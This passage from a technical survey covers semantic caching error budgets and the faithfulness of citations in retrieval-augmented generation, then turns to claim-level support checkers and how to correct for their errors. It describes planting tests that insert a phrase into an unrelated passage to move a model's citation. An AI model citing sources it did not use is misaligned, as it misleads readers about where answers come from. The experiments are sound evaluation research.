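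Luis Gaspar Schroeder and colleagues introduced vCache in 2025 to let the operator set the budget instead of the cut-off. For each stored answer, vCache learns a curve that relates similarity to the chance that the answer is right. It learns from the questions it passes on to the model, since the model's new answer shows whether the stored one would have been acceptable. Let r be a cautious estimate of the chance that the stored answer is wrong for a new question, and δ the budget. If r is larger than δ, vCache reuses the answer with probability δ/r and otherwise calls the model. The chance of returning a wrong answer is then at most

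r × (δ/r) = δ

With r = 5% and δ = 1%, it reuses the answer one time in five. The guarantee depends on the curves having the right shape and the questions continuing to come from the same mixture.

The method is safe but seldom reuses answers, because it must first observe at least four outcomes for each one. Cui and colleagues found that vCache kept within its error budget in 14 of the 15 tests, but on the three streams in random order it made only 12% to 55% of the errors it was allowed. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026), a reimplementation of vCache also stayed far below its error target and reused answers for at most a few percent of questions. *MVR-cache* (2026) keeps vCache's rule but uses several vectors per question to compare them. It reuses more answers under the same error bound but needs training for each dataset.

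Cui and colleagues' own method, Surplus, pools evidence across questions that paraphrase one another. It ranks questions by risk and reuses answers, starting with the safest, until the estimated errors approach the budget. To check the estimate, it sends the model a random 20% of the questions it would have answered from the cache. Each wrong stored answer found this way stands for about four that reached users, because (1 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 4. If the estimated total exceeds the budget, Surplus becomes stricter. It kept within budget in all 15 tests and reused 40% more answers than vCache on the three randomly ordered streams.

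These budgets limit wrong reused answers as a share of all questions, so the error rate among reused answers can be much higher. On web searches with a budget of 1%, Surplus reused answers for 6.9% of questions, and 0.66% of all questions received a wrong one, so about one in ten reused answers was wrong. For vCache, nearly 12% of reused answers were wrong.

The bound also depends on who decides that an answer is wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) points out that vCache limits how often reused answers disagree with the language model, not how often they are false. The model in the paper's test was right only 8% to 38% of the time, and 62% to 92% of the answers that vCache reused were wrong. A stricter judge also leaves less to reuse. With a 1% budget, Surplus reused answers for an average of 25.5% of chat prompts under the benchmark's own labels, but only 4.8% in a run where the language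 model Qwen3.8-27B judged each match.

An operator of a semantic cache can reduce the risk by requiring names, places and dates in the two questions to match exactly, which would separate questions about Galveston from questions about Pensacola. The cache should also record which version of each explanation an answer relied on, so that when an editor corrects E2, the software can delete every stored answer based on the old text.

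## Citing sources, and whether the model used them

When an editor corrects E2, the software can delete every cached answer based on the old text only if it has a record of which answers used it. In most systems the only such record is the citation. A reader who doubts an answer also starts from the citation. Both uses depend on the model having drawn on the source it cites, and several experiments since 2024 have shown that this is not a safe assumption.

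### Ways to attach a citation

The simplest way to get citations is to number the inserted chunks and tell the model to write the number of the supporting chunk after each claim. The model then produces the answer and its citations in one pass. However, it may omit a number or write the wrong one, and *C²-Cite* (2026) notes that the method depends on how precisely the model follows the format in the prompt.

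Alternatively, the model writes its answer without citations, and a second step finds a source for each sentence. Usually software searches the store with the finished sentence, as it would with a question, and attaches the best match. *C²-Cite* describes another version that traces a sentence back through signals inside the model, such as which passages it attended to while writing. That takes more computation and requires access to the model's internals.

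Some providers build citing into the interface. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a feature that splits each supplied document into sentences before the model reads it. The model writes pointers in a fixed format, and software converts each pointer into the exact text and its location, given as character positions for plain text, page numbers for a PDF, or block numbers if the developer has already divided the text. Because software copies the quoted words from the document, the model can't misquote them, but it can still quote a sentence that doesn't support its claim.

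If the developer supplies E2 as plain text, it is split into two sentences, and the model could cite only the second, which makes little sense alone. If the developer supplies E2 as a single block, a citation returns both sentences. Each document can also have a title and a context field, which the model receives but can't quote. The context field is a good place for scope notes and model-written descriptions.

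The interface doesn't guarantee a citation for every claim. When developers ask Claude to extract values from a document, Anthropic advises them to check that each value has at least one citation. It also warns that Claude may produce few or no citations when told to return only JSON, a format for structured data.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the first two methods on four sets of questions and claims, using Llama 3.1 8B for almost every run. They measured correctness as the harmonic mean of precision P (the share of the citations given that are right) and recall R (the share of the right citations that the system gave):

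correctness = 2PR / (P + R)

Coverage is the share of reference citations that appear in the response. The closest comparison is between the two basic systems with retrieval, which differ mainly in when they add citations.

| Test set | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE, open questions | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
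| LongBench-Cite, long documents | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS, scientific papers | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER, claims to verify | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Citing afterwards gave higher coverage than citing while writing on all four sets, by 1 to 28 points, and lower correctness on three of them. More elaborate methods made the trade-off sharper on FEVER. A method that reasons step by step before citing as it writes reached 93.7% correctness and 27.2% coverage there, while a method that repeatedly searches for evidence and checks it afterwards reached 76.6% correctness and 74.4% coverage. On ALCE the second method was better on both measures and took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 17 for the first.

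Some of these numbers are hard to interpret. The paper defines coverage and recall in almost the same words, yet it reports 88.1% recall and 27.2% coverage for the step-by-step method on FEVER. The highest correctness on ALCE, 88.1%, came from a run that added citations after answering, without any retrieval. Adding retrieval lowered it to 34.0%, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that retrieval improves citations the most.

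Two library experts also checked 100 responses for each combination of method and test set. The cited sources adequately supported every claim in 78% of responses when citations were added afterwards, and in 69% when the model cited as it wrote. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, and citing while writing when precision matters most, as in strict fact-checking.

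### Why it matters which source the model used

A reader who only wants to confirm a claim can use any source that supports it, including one found after the model made the claim. But a source found afterwards doesn't show how the model arrived at the claim. Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful only if the source influenced the statement, so they call citations added afterwards unfaithful by design. Saxena and colleagues nevertheless recommend this method for high-stakes uses.

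The difference shows when an answer is wrong. Suppose the tide store still holds an old note that wrongly says Pensacola gets two high tides a day, and the model learned the same error in training. The model writes "two" from what it learned in training, and the second step finds the old note and cites it. An editor who follows the citation will conclude that the note caused the error, and delete it. The model will then give the same answer with a citation to E1, because the error is in its weights.

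Searching for a source afterwards also favours sources that agree with the answer. The store contained E2, which contradicts the answer, but a search for text resembling "Pensacola gets two high tides a day" would probably rank the old note higher. The note then looks like independent confirmation to the reader, although the system chose it because it matched the answer.

A model that cites as it writes receives the passages before it answers, so its citations could reflect the passages it used, but we can't tell from the answer's text alone whether they do. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either cite nothing or name its memory as the source.

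### The planting test

One can test what a citation depends on by changing something that shouldn't affect it. For example, if the answer stays the same, adding irrelevant words to a passage should not make the model cite that passage. In the 2025 version of their paper, Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They used 1,444 real questions from the Natural Questions dataset, each with five Wikipedia passages.

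1. The model answers the question and cites passages.
2. Software takes a phrase that has a citation, typically about four tokens long, and adds it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage in its input.
4. If the same phrase appears in the new answer, software checks whether the model now cites the altered passage for it.

In one case the model was asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The software added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model again answered "Carl Weathers" and cited the Nixon passage along with its two original sources.

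| Passage that received the phrase | Phrases planted | Phrase appeared again | Altered passage cited | Share of answers where the phrase appeared again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The paper's best-known result, the 57% figure, measures how often planting words in a passage attracted a citation to it. It covers only the most effective of the three placements, and only the cases where the planted phrase appeared again. The abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which people often misread as meaning that more than half of the model's ordinary citations are false.

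Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered passages contained enough information to justify the citation. Given only the altered passage, the model produced the phrase again in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it had all the passages it originally cited. Most altered passages therefore probably didn't contain the claim. But even with all the cited passages, the model usually didn't repeat the phrase, which suggests that its answers vary a good deal when its input changes.

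### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They added a control, which runs the same context without the planted words, and subtracted its result:

effect of planting = P(cites altered passage | words planted) − P(cites it | words removed)

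They also required exactly one citation per sentence. Command R+ could add the altered passage to its list of citations, but Qwen could cite it only by replacing the source it had cited before.

Their example is the question "Who plays Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight?" The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited his Wikipedia article. Another of the five passages in its input was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When software added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of the summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

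The main test planted four words in a passage that the retriever had returned and the answer had not cited.

| Question set | Citation moved to the altered passage | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 0 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 29 of 319 (9.1%) | 0 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 64 of 433 (14.8%) | 0 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 25 of 864 (2.9%) | 0 |

Khan and Bhuyan put this at about one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. That fits two of the three Wikipedia sets, but the rate on QAMPARI was one in eleven. The much lower rate on RAGTruth could come from its web text or its longer answers. The model's rate clearly varies from one set of questions to another.

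The control is zero here because removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and a model that always picks the most probable next token will then repeat its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that claim. When the software instead swapped in a passage from another question, the control had to be run. Without any planted words, the four models in the study together cited the swapped-in passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

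The control made a large difference in the remaining variant, where the words go into a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. A loose scorer might count any citation of that passage in the new answer as a success for the planted words.

| Question set | Passage cited anywhere, words planted | Passage cited anywhere, control | Difference | Effect counting only the claim's own citation |
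|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points | +13.0 points |
| QAMPARI | 78.9% | 100% | −21.1 | +13.0 |
| HAGRID | 82.0% | 100% | −18.0 | +19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 89.6% | 100% | −10.4 | +10.6 |

The raw rates of 79% to 90% look like very strong evidence of unfaithful citing, but they are an artefact of how the test selects passages. It uses only passages that the answer already cites, so the control rate is 100% and planting words can only lower it. When scoring covers only the citation attached to the claim in question, the effect is 11 to 20 points, and only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate.

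The 57% doesn't need this correction. It comes from passages that Command R+ had not cited, so removing the planted phrase restores the original input, for which the model's answer did not cite the passage. If the model ran with some randomness, the control would be slightly above zero, but far below 100%. The 55% should also hold, because Wallat and colleagues counted a citation only when it was attached to the planted phrase.

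Another of Khan and Bhuyan's objections does affect the 57%. Wallat and colleagues discarded the answers in which the planted phrase did not appear again. Khan and Bhuyan kept all answers, because the chosen words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted, so their reappearance doesn't show that the planting worked. The 273 moved citations are 39% of all 702 planted phrases. This is a minimum, since the discarded answers may include more moved citations.

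That still leaves a wide gap between 39% and 14% on the same set of questions. The rule of one citation per sentence may explain part of it, because adding a source is easier than replacing one. The models, the retrieval and the choice of planted words also differed, and no experiment has separated these causes.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may have been following instructions when it moved its citations. The prompt told it to use the passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the claim. They have not checked a sample by hand to see how often this explanation fits. The test also can't show that the answer came from memory, because Qwen may have learned from the right article that Ledger played the Joker and then chosen a citation by matching words. In either case, a shallow match is enough to move the citation, so the citation is a poor record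 of where the answer came from.

### Training for correct answers doesn't help

Developers now train search agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer matches a reference. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the same Qwen model and given the same five passages per question.

| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
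|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no further training | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

None of the models was reliably better than its base model. The only statistically significant difference was for the worse, as R-Search's citations moved 3.0 points more often than its base model's on RAGTruth. The test would probably have detected a change of about seven points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

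The reward explains the result well enough. It depends on the answer and, for R-Search, on steps in the search, but never on the citation, so citing the wrong passage doesn't lower an agent's reward. But the comparison has weaknesses. The agents had learned to run their own searches over several rounds, while the test gave them fixed passages and asked for one reply, so they might cite differently when they search for themselves. Search-R1 also declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model.

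Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training and penalizing the model whenever a planted phrase changes its citation. The test takes little compute and needs no second model as a judge. But the model could learn to ignore phrases added to the end of a passage without changing how it chooses its sources, so developers would need a different test to measure the result.

### What happens inside the model when it cites

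Researchers can also look for the cause of a citation inside the model. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied Llama 3.1 8B with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another to find out which ones matter. They ran each question twice. In one run the model received a relevant sentence, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other an unrelated sentence of the same form. After the answer, the model either opens a square bracket to start a citation or ends the sentence with a full stop. The measure was the difference D between the logits of those two tokens:

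score = (D after patching − D unrelated) / (D relevant − D unrelated)

A score of 1 means that copying a value from the relevant run into the unrelated one is enough by itself to restore the citation, and a score of 0 means that copying it has no effect.

The process begins when an early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries the result forward to "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the internal values at that word in the question between the two runs was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was worded identically in both. Many components in layers 10 to 20 of the model's 32 then contribute. Disrupting one attention head there removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%. Several conditions apparently have to hold together before the model cites.

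If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the position where it writes the answer should be among those that most affect which document it cites, but it was not. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names between document and question and may run alongside answering as a partly separate process. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. They also studied only one small model.

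E2's text doesn't contain "Pensacola". If name matching works the same way in other systems, a model might cite a passage about Pensacola's beaches instead, even when E2 supplied the explanation. Naming the town in E2 itself would help, but naming it in a separate entry used only for searching would not.

Changing the components also changed how often the model cited documents. Multiplying the outputs of those that favour citing by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations on simple questions, and weakening the components that citing depends on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On 6,808 harder questions that need several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. However, a citation added this way is no better evidence that the model used the document.

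Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, used internal signals to detect citations that the source doesn't support. Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, wrote reports from up to 15 documents. A larger model judged 93 of the smaller model's 301 citations and 107 of the larger one's 572 to be unsupported. A classifier then tried to tell the two kinds apart using four measurements taken as the model wrote each citation number:

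- how closely the number's internal representation matches the passages the model attends to;
- how much attention goes to the very first token of the input, which models seem to use when combining information over a long text;
- how strongly the feed-forward layers, which hold much of what a model learned in training, change the model's internal state;
- whether that change points in the same direction as the one made by attention, which brings in information from the documents.

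On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.715 for the smaller model and 0.737 for the larger. A simpler signal, how low a probability the model gave its own citation number, scored 0.638 and 0.670, so the detector's four measurements are a moderate improvement. At the setting reported for the larger model, the detector caught about two thirds of the unsupported citations, but two out of three of its warnings were false alarms.

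Supported citations came with stronger activity in the feed-forward layers, although earlier work had blamed false statements on too much reliance on memory. Dassen and colleagues interpret this as memory confirming what the document contains. The activity could also be stronger because models cite best when they already know the answer, which is the pattern that worries Wallat and colleagues. Dassen and colleagues reject that explanation because correct citations also show a close match with the attended passages. This held for the smaller model, but in the larger one the match was higher, lower or no different depending on the classifier. The labels record only whether the source supports the statement, so the detector can't be used to tell whether the model used the source.

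An operator without access to a model's internals can test a single answer by changing its source. Wallat and colleagues state that if the relevant information in a cited document changes, the answer or the way the model reaches it should change too. Someone could alter a copy of E2 to call the Gulf "a wide open bay" and ask the Pensacola question again. If the model still explains the tide by a nearly closed basin and cites E2, the explanation came from somewhere else. If the answer follows the altered text, the model used the altered E2, although it may not have needed E2 for the original answer.

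### Citations and readers' trust

Misleading citations would do less harm if readers ignored them or checked them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, ran an experiment with 303 people recruited online. Each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were at most three sentences long and came with no citation, one or five. For some participants the citations were the top Google results for the answer, and for others they were links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

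The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Readers trusted answers with citations more, even though no cited page had contributed to the answers. Even the valid citations were added after GPT-4 had written them.

The abstract also reports that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the published numbers support this only weakly. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, having citations added 0.39 points and having random ones took away 0.27, so answers with random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. Given the reported spread of the ratings, the margin of error on that difference is roughly 0.2, and larger after allowing for each person having rated ten answers. The safer conclusion is that valid citations raise trust a little, and that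 random ones lose most of that gain without clearly lowering trust below that of an answer with no citations.

Participants could hover the mouse over a citation to see its web address, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. More than half of the participants who saw citations never checked one. People gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked, but the experiment can't show that checking lowered their trust, because they chose which ones to check. Ding and colleagues expected the causation to run the other way, with people checking the answers they already doubted.

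Expert readers may be no more careful. In their introduction, Dassen and colleagues cited Shakespeare's *Sonnets* for the claim that citations increase a reader's trust, and they admitted only at the end of the paper that the citation was false.

Ding and colleagues found that even participants who looked at a random citation did not significantly change their ratings of later answers. An operator therefore can't count on readers to notice and report bad citations, and has to check them before or soon after the answers go out.

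## Checking that a source supports a claim

A single verdict on a whole answer is too coarse, because one sentence can contain a correct statement and a false one. The usual check therefore goes claim by claim:

1. Split the answer into claims, and set aside sentences that make none, such as greetings and advice.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It usually has one high tide a day" becomes "Pensacola usually has one high tide a day".
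3. Fetch the text that the answer cites, in the version the model received.
4. Judge whether that text supports the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The score does not show whether the model used the source.

### Fixing the rule before counting

Suppose a model cites E2 for this answer: "Pensacola usually has one high tide a day. The shape of the Gulf weakens the twice-daily tide, so every Gulf port has one tide a day."

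| Claim | What E2 contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pensacola usually has one high tide a day | A diurnal tide along much of the northern Gulf coast, but no town | Depends on the rule |
| The shape of the Gulf weakens the twice-daily tide | The same statement, about much of the northern coast | Supported |
| Every Gulf port has one tide a day | Nothing beyond that coast | Overstated |

The score is 1/3 if the checker may use only E2's words, and 2/3 if the checker may also assume that readers know where Pensacola is. The answer and the source are the same either way, so the operator has to set the rule before anyone starts counting.

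E2 describes "much of" the coast, which leaves room for exceptions. If the generous rule accepts any town on that coast, it will also accept the false claim that Galveston has one high tide a day. Naming the towns in E2 would be better. Until an editor does that, the checker can record the Pensacola claim as implicitly supported and report both scores. *Reason and Verify* (Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot, 2026) sorts verdicts into eight categories that separate explicit from implicit support.

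Cases like this are common in the tests used to measure checkers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 claims from 14 such tests and found at least 159 with disputable labels. In a fifth of these, the verdict depended on knowledge that the document did not contain. For example, confirming one claim about a football match requires knowing that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

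### Splitting without losing the explanation

The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a model select the sentences that can be checked, make them understandable on their own, identify the relationships between their parts, and then split them. The third step matters most for explanations. Splitting "Pensacola has one high tide a day because the Gulf is nearly closed" into two facts would lose the causal link, and a source could support both facts without connecting them, so the link should be a separate claim.

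The size of the pieces also affects the score. If the splitter added the trivial claim that Pensacola is on the Gulf, and the rule allowed geographical facts, the score would rise from 2/3 to 3/4 without any change in the answer. Smaller pieces are not always easier to check. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), earlier studies found that the effect of splitting varies with the length of the input and the strength of the checker. Two systems' scores are comparable only if the same method split both sets of answers.

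A checker can reach the wrong verdict on a claim that lacks context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a claim about John Smith's view of government regulation that omits which regulation he meant. A checker might find his views on AI or healthcare and wrongly reject the claim. People often disagree about whether a claim contains enough context, so the paper proposes judging a rewritten claim by its effect on the final verdict.

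Some sentences should not be checked. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that counting examples and hypothetical cases as claims can unfairly lower a score. Seo and colleagues used a language model to filter out statements that could not be checked on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", which removed about 42% of their original collection.

### Entailment models

A checker can wrongly reject a supported claim or wrongly accept an unsupported one. Plain accuracy says little about the second error when unsupported claims are rare. If 11% of claims are unsupported, a checker that accepts everything is 89% accurate. A better measure is balanced accuracy:

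balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends using balanced accuracy to choose a checker because, unlike accuracy or F1, it does not depend on how common the errors are. A checker that accepts everything gets only 50% on this measure.

The automatic checkers that need the least computation are entailment models, trained to decide whether one text follows from another. MiniCheck is a widely used example. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports that MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version has a balanced accuracy of 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets with human labels for whether a document supports a claim. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), a smaller version was 83.1% accurate on about 3,000 labelled claims from biographies, close to GPT-4o's 84.3%.

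Trained checkers do worse on kinds of error that were not in their training data. On the fine-grained errors in *InFi-Check* (2026), MiniCheck's balanced accuracy was 68.4% and GPT-4o's was 90.0%, while the researchers' own models, trained for the task, reached more than 93%. MiniCheck is also weak on claims that combine several facts. On a dataset of such claims, Seo and colleagues gave it a score of 74.9 (the average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported ones), against 85.3 for OpenAI's o1 with worked examples in its prompt. Another small model, which they trained on synthetic claims that draw on several documents, scored 81.0. An operator whose answers often combine two explanations, as the one about the flooded road does, should test a trained checker on that kind of claim before using it.

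### Language models as judges

A general language model can judge whether a source supports a claim if its prompt contains the claim, the source and the rule. A decision model, a new type of model that returns probabilities instead of text, can do this too. In November 2026, decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, and the best scored 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reached the same score by splitting each claim into parts, checking the parts with up to three models, and counting a contradiction only when two models agreed. Hobbs and Hinson's company sells this checker, but they have published its verdict on every claim.

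Checkers with similar overall scores can make different errors. The table also includes results from *CiteCheck* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on 500 good and 500 bad citations from a Chinese question-answering system.

| Checker | Test | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model | LLM-AggreFact | 89.1% | 66.6% |
| GauntletScore, up to three models | LLM-AggreFact | 81.9% | 77.2% |
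| General frontier model | A tenth of LLM-AggreFact | 79.7% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o | CiteCheck | 96.2% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | CiteCheck | 99.4% | 39.4% |

Small models that Xu and colleagues trained for the task did better than GPT-4o, and the best was right on 90.6% of the CiteCheck citations.

Results depend on the type of text at least as much as on the checker. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 90.6% on one LLM-AggreFact dataset but 60.0% on ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions. The leading systems all scored between 59% and 61% on ExpertQA. Summaries of long news articles are also difficult, because a summary can be right except for one detail. In a dataset of these, GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its models working alone caught 21. More than half of the gain came from reading each summary one sentence at a time.

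*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports that frontier models accept 40% to 63% of legal citations in which the source discusses the right topic but makes a different point. Citing E2 for the claim that Mobile has unusually small tides would be an error of this kind.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues found the opposite tendency in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026). They introduced errors into about 60% of the claims in a long report on 25 topics, which contained 624 pairs of claims and citations. Eight judges caught roughly 86% of even the subtlest errors, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. No judge was reliably better than the others at judging support, although the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

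The type of error probably explains much of the difference. Many of Leung and colleagues' edits made a claim contradict its source, for instance by changing a date or reversing cause and effect. In the legal test, the source is on the right topic but doesn't make the point, so the judge has to detect that something is missing. An operator should therefore test a checker on real errors from the system it will check, since artificial errors may make it seem to catch more than it does.

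The choice of judge also matters. *VeriCite* (2025) reports that, on 200 questions, a citation system gave worse answers and citations when the model that wrote the answers also checked them than when a separate entailment model did. Replacing the entailment model with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 barely improved the results. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) lists models' preference for their own writing among the known faults of model judges, and treats any single verdict as uncertain.

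Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 language models that Seo and colleagues tested as judges. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) also improved a judge by showing it errors that people had marked. An operator could use the Pensacola claim as an example, paired with the verdict that the chosen rule requires.

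### Uncertainty estimates

The probabilities that a model assigned to its own words can also be used to check support, but they are a weak guide. In Dassen and colleagues' experiment, the probability of the citation number predicted whether the source supported the claim only moderately better than chance.

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use such probabilities to estimate whether a claim is true, not whether the source supports it. Their method, FRANQ, combines three estimates:

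P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + (1 − P(supported)) × P(true if unsupported)

An entailment-style model estimates the probability that the retrieved passages support the claim. For long answers, P(true if supported) comes from the probability that the language model assigned to the claim's words with the passages in its input, and P(true if unsupported) comes from the probability it assigned without them. Both figures are then adjusted using claims whose truth is already known.

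Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Pensacola claim has a 50% chance of being supported, a 95% chance of being true if supported, and an 80% chance of being true if not. Its overall probability of being true is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.875, so the system would keep a true claim that a strict check against E2 would reject.

Fadeeva and colleagues found that FRANQ detected false claims in answers from small open models more accurately than existing methods did. The method is weaker when the source is wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models become more confident in statements that appear in the retrieved text, whether or not the statements are true. A false note that Pensacola gets two high tides a day would therefore tend to raise both P(supported) and P(true if supported) for that claim.

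### People

Human judgement is the standard for all these checkers, but people make mistakes too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on answers from 45 systems. The judges sometimes overlooked a supporting sentence in the middle or at the end of a passage. When a judge and GPT-4o disagreed, another human reviewer agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original judge.

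Agreement figures for people are easy to misread. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In one experiment reported in *ragR* (2026), one annotator marked all 30 statements as supported and the other marked 29, so they agreed on 96.7% of the statements. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was zero because always answering "supported" would match the second annotator just as often. Across the whole study, the two annotators agreed on 95% to 100% of items. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) similarly reports an agreement statistic of 0.01 among three annotators whose faithfulness ratings averaged 4.78 out of 5. A near-zero value can mean that almost every item deserved the same label, so reports of kappa should include the raw agreement and the share of each label.

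People agree much less often on difficult claims. Seo and colleagues had two people review each of 344 claims. For each claim, at least one model had rejected the official label, and three model judges had found its reasons sound. The reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the claims. After further review, the group decided that 117 of the original labels were wrong, or 6.7% of all 1,749 claims. Correcting these labels and removing the disputed claims moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth among nine checkers. A two-point difference between checkers on a public leaderboard may therefore be due more to labelling mistakes than to a difference in accuracy.

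### What checker errors do to the result

Suppose an operator checks 1,000 claims, of which 110 are unsupported. The checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

| | Claims | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 110 | 88 | 22 |
| Supported | 890 | 89 | 801 |
| Total | 1,000 | 177 | 823 |

If 11% of claims are unsupported, and a checker flags 80% of those and 10% of the supported claims, about half of its flags are wrong because supported claims are so much more common. The apparent error rate is then 17.7% instead of 11%, and the faithfulness score is 82.3% instead of 89%.

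An operator who knows the checker's two error rates can reverse the distortion. The apparent rate is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

apparent rate = catch rate × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

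true rate = (apparent rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Here the corrected share is (0.177 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.11. The formula corrects only the total and does not show which 89 flags are wrong, so someone still has to read the flagged claims before removing any.

The size of the distortion depends on how common unsupported claims are. With these two rates, the checker overstates the error rate when fewer than a third of claims are unsupported, and understates it above that. The checker also makes improvements look smaller. If a better prompt halved the true rate from 11% to 5.5%, the apparent rate would fall only from 17.7% to 13.9%.

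Real checkers often raise more false alarms than this one. RAGTruth, one of the LLM-AggreFact datasets, contains answers from RAG systems. Hobbs and Hinson's checker caught 90.8% of its 1,269 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 15.1% of its 15,102 supported ones. That is about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the checker's flags were wrong.

The formula needs accurate rates. If the operator puts the false alarm rate at 12% when it is really 10%, the corrected figure falls from 11% to 8.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the checker is weak. A checker that catches 40% and wrongly flags 30% would flag 31.1% of the same 1,000 claims. If the operator put its false alarm rate at 32%, the formula would return −11%, which is impossible.

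To estimate the checker's false alarm rate and catch rate, people label a sample of claims and compare their labels with the checker's verdicts. About 860 supported claims are enough to measure a false alarm rate of 10% to within two points. Since unsupported claims are rare, the same sample will contain only about 110 of them, enough to measure a catch rate of 80% to within about seven points. This larger error matters less because it changes the corrected figure by only about one point. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in these estimates.

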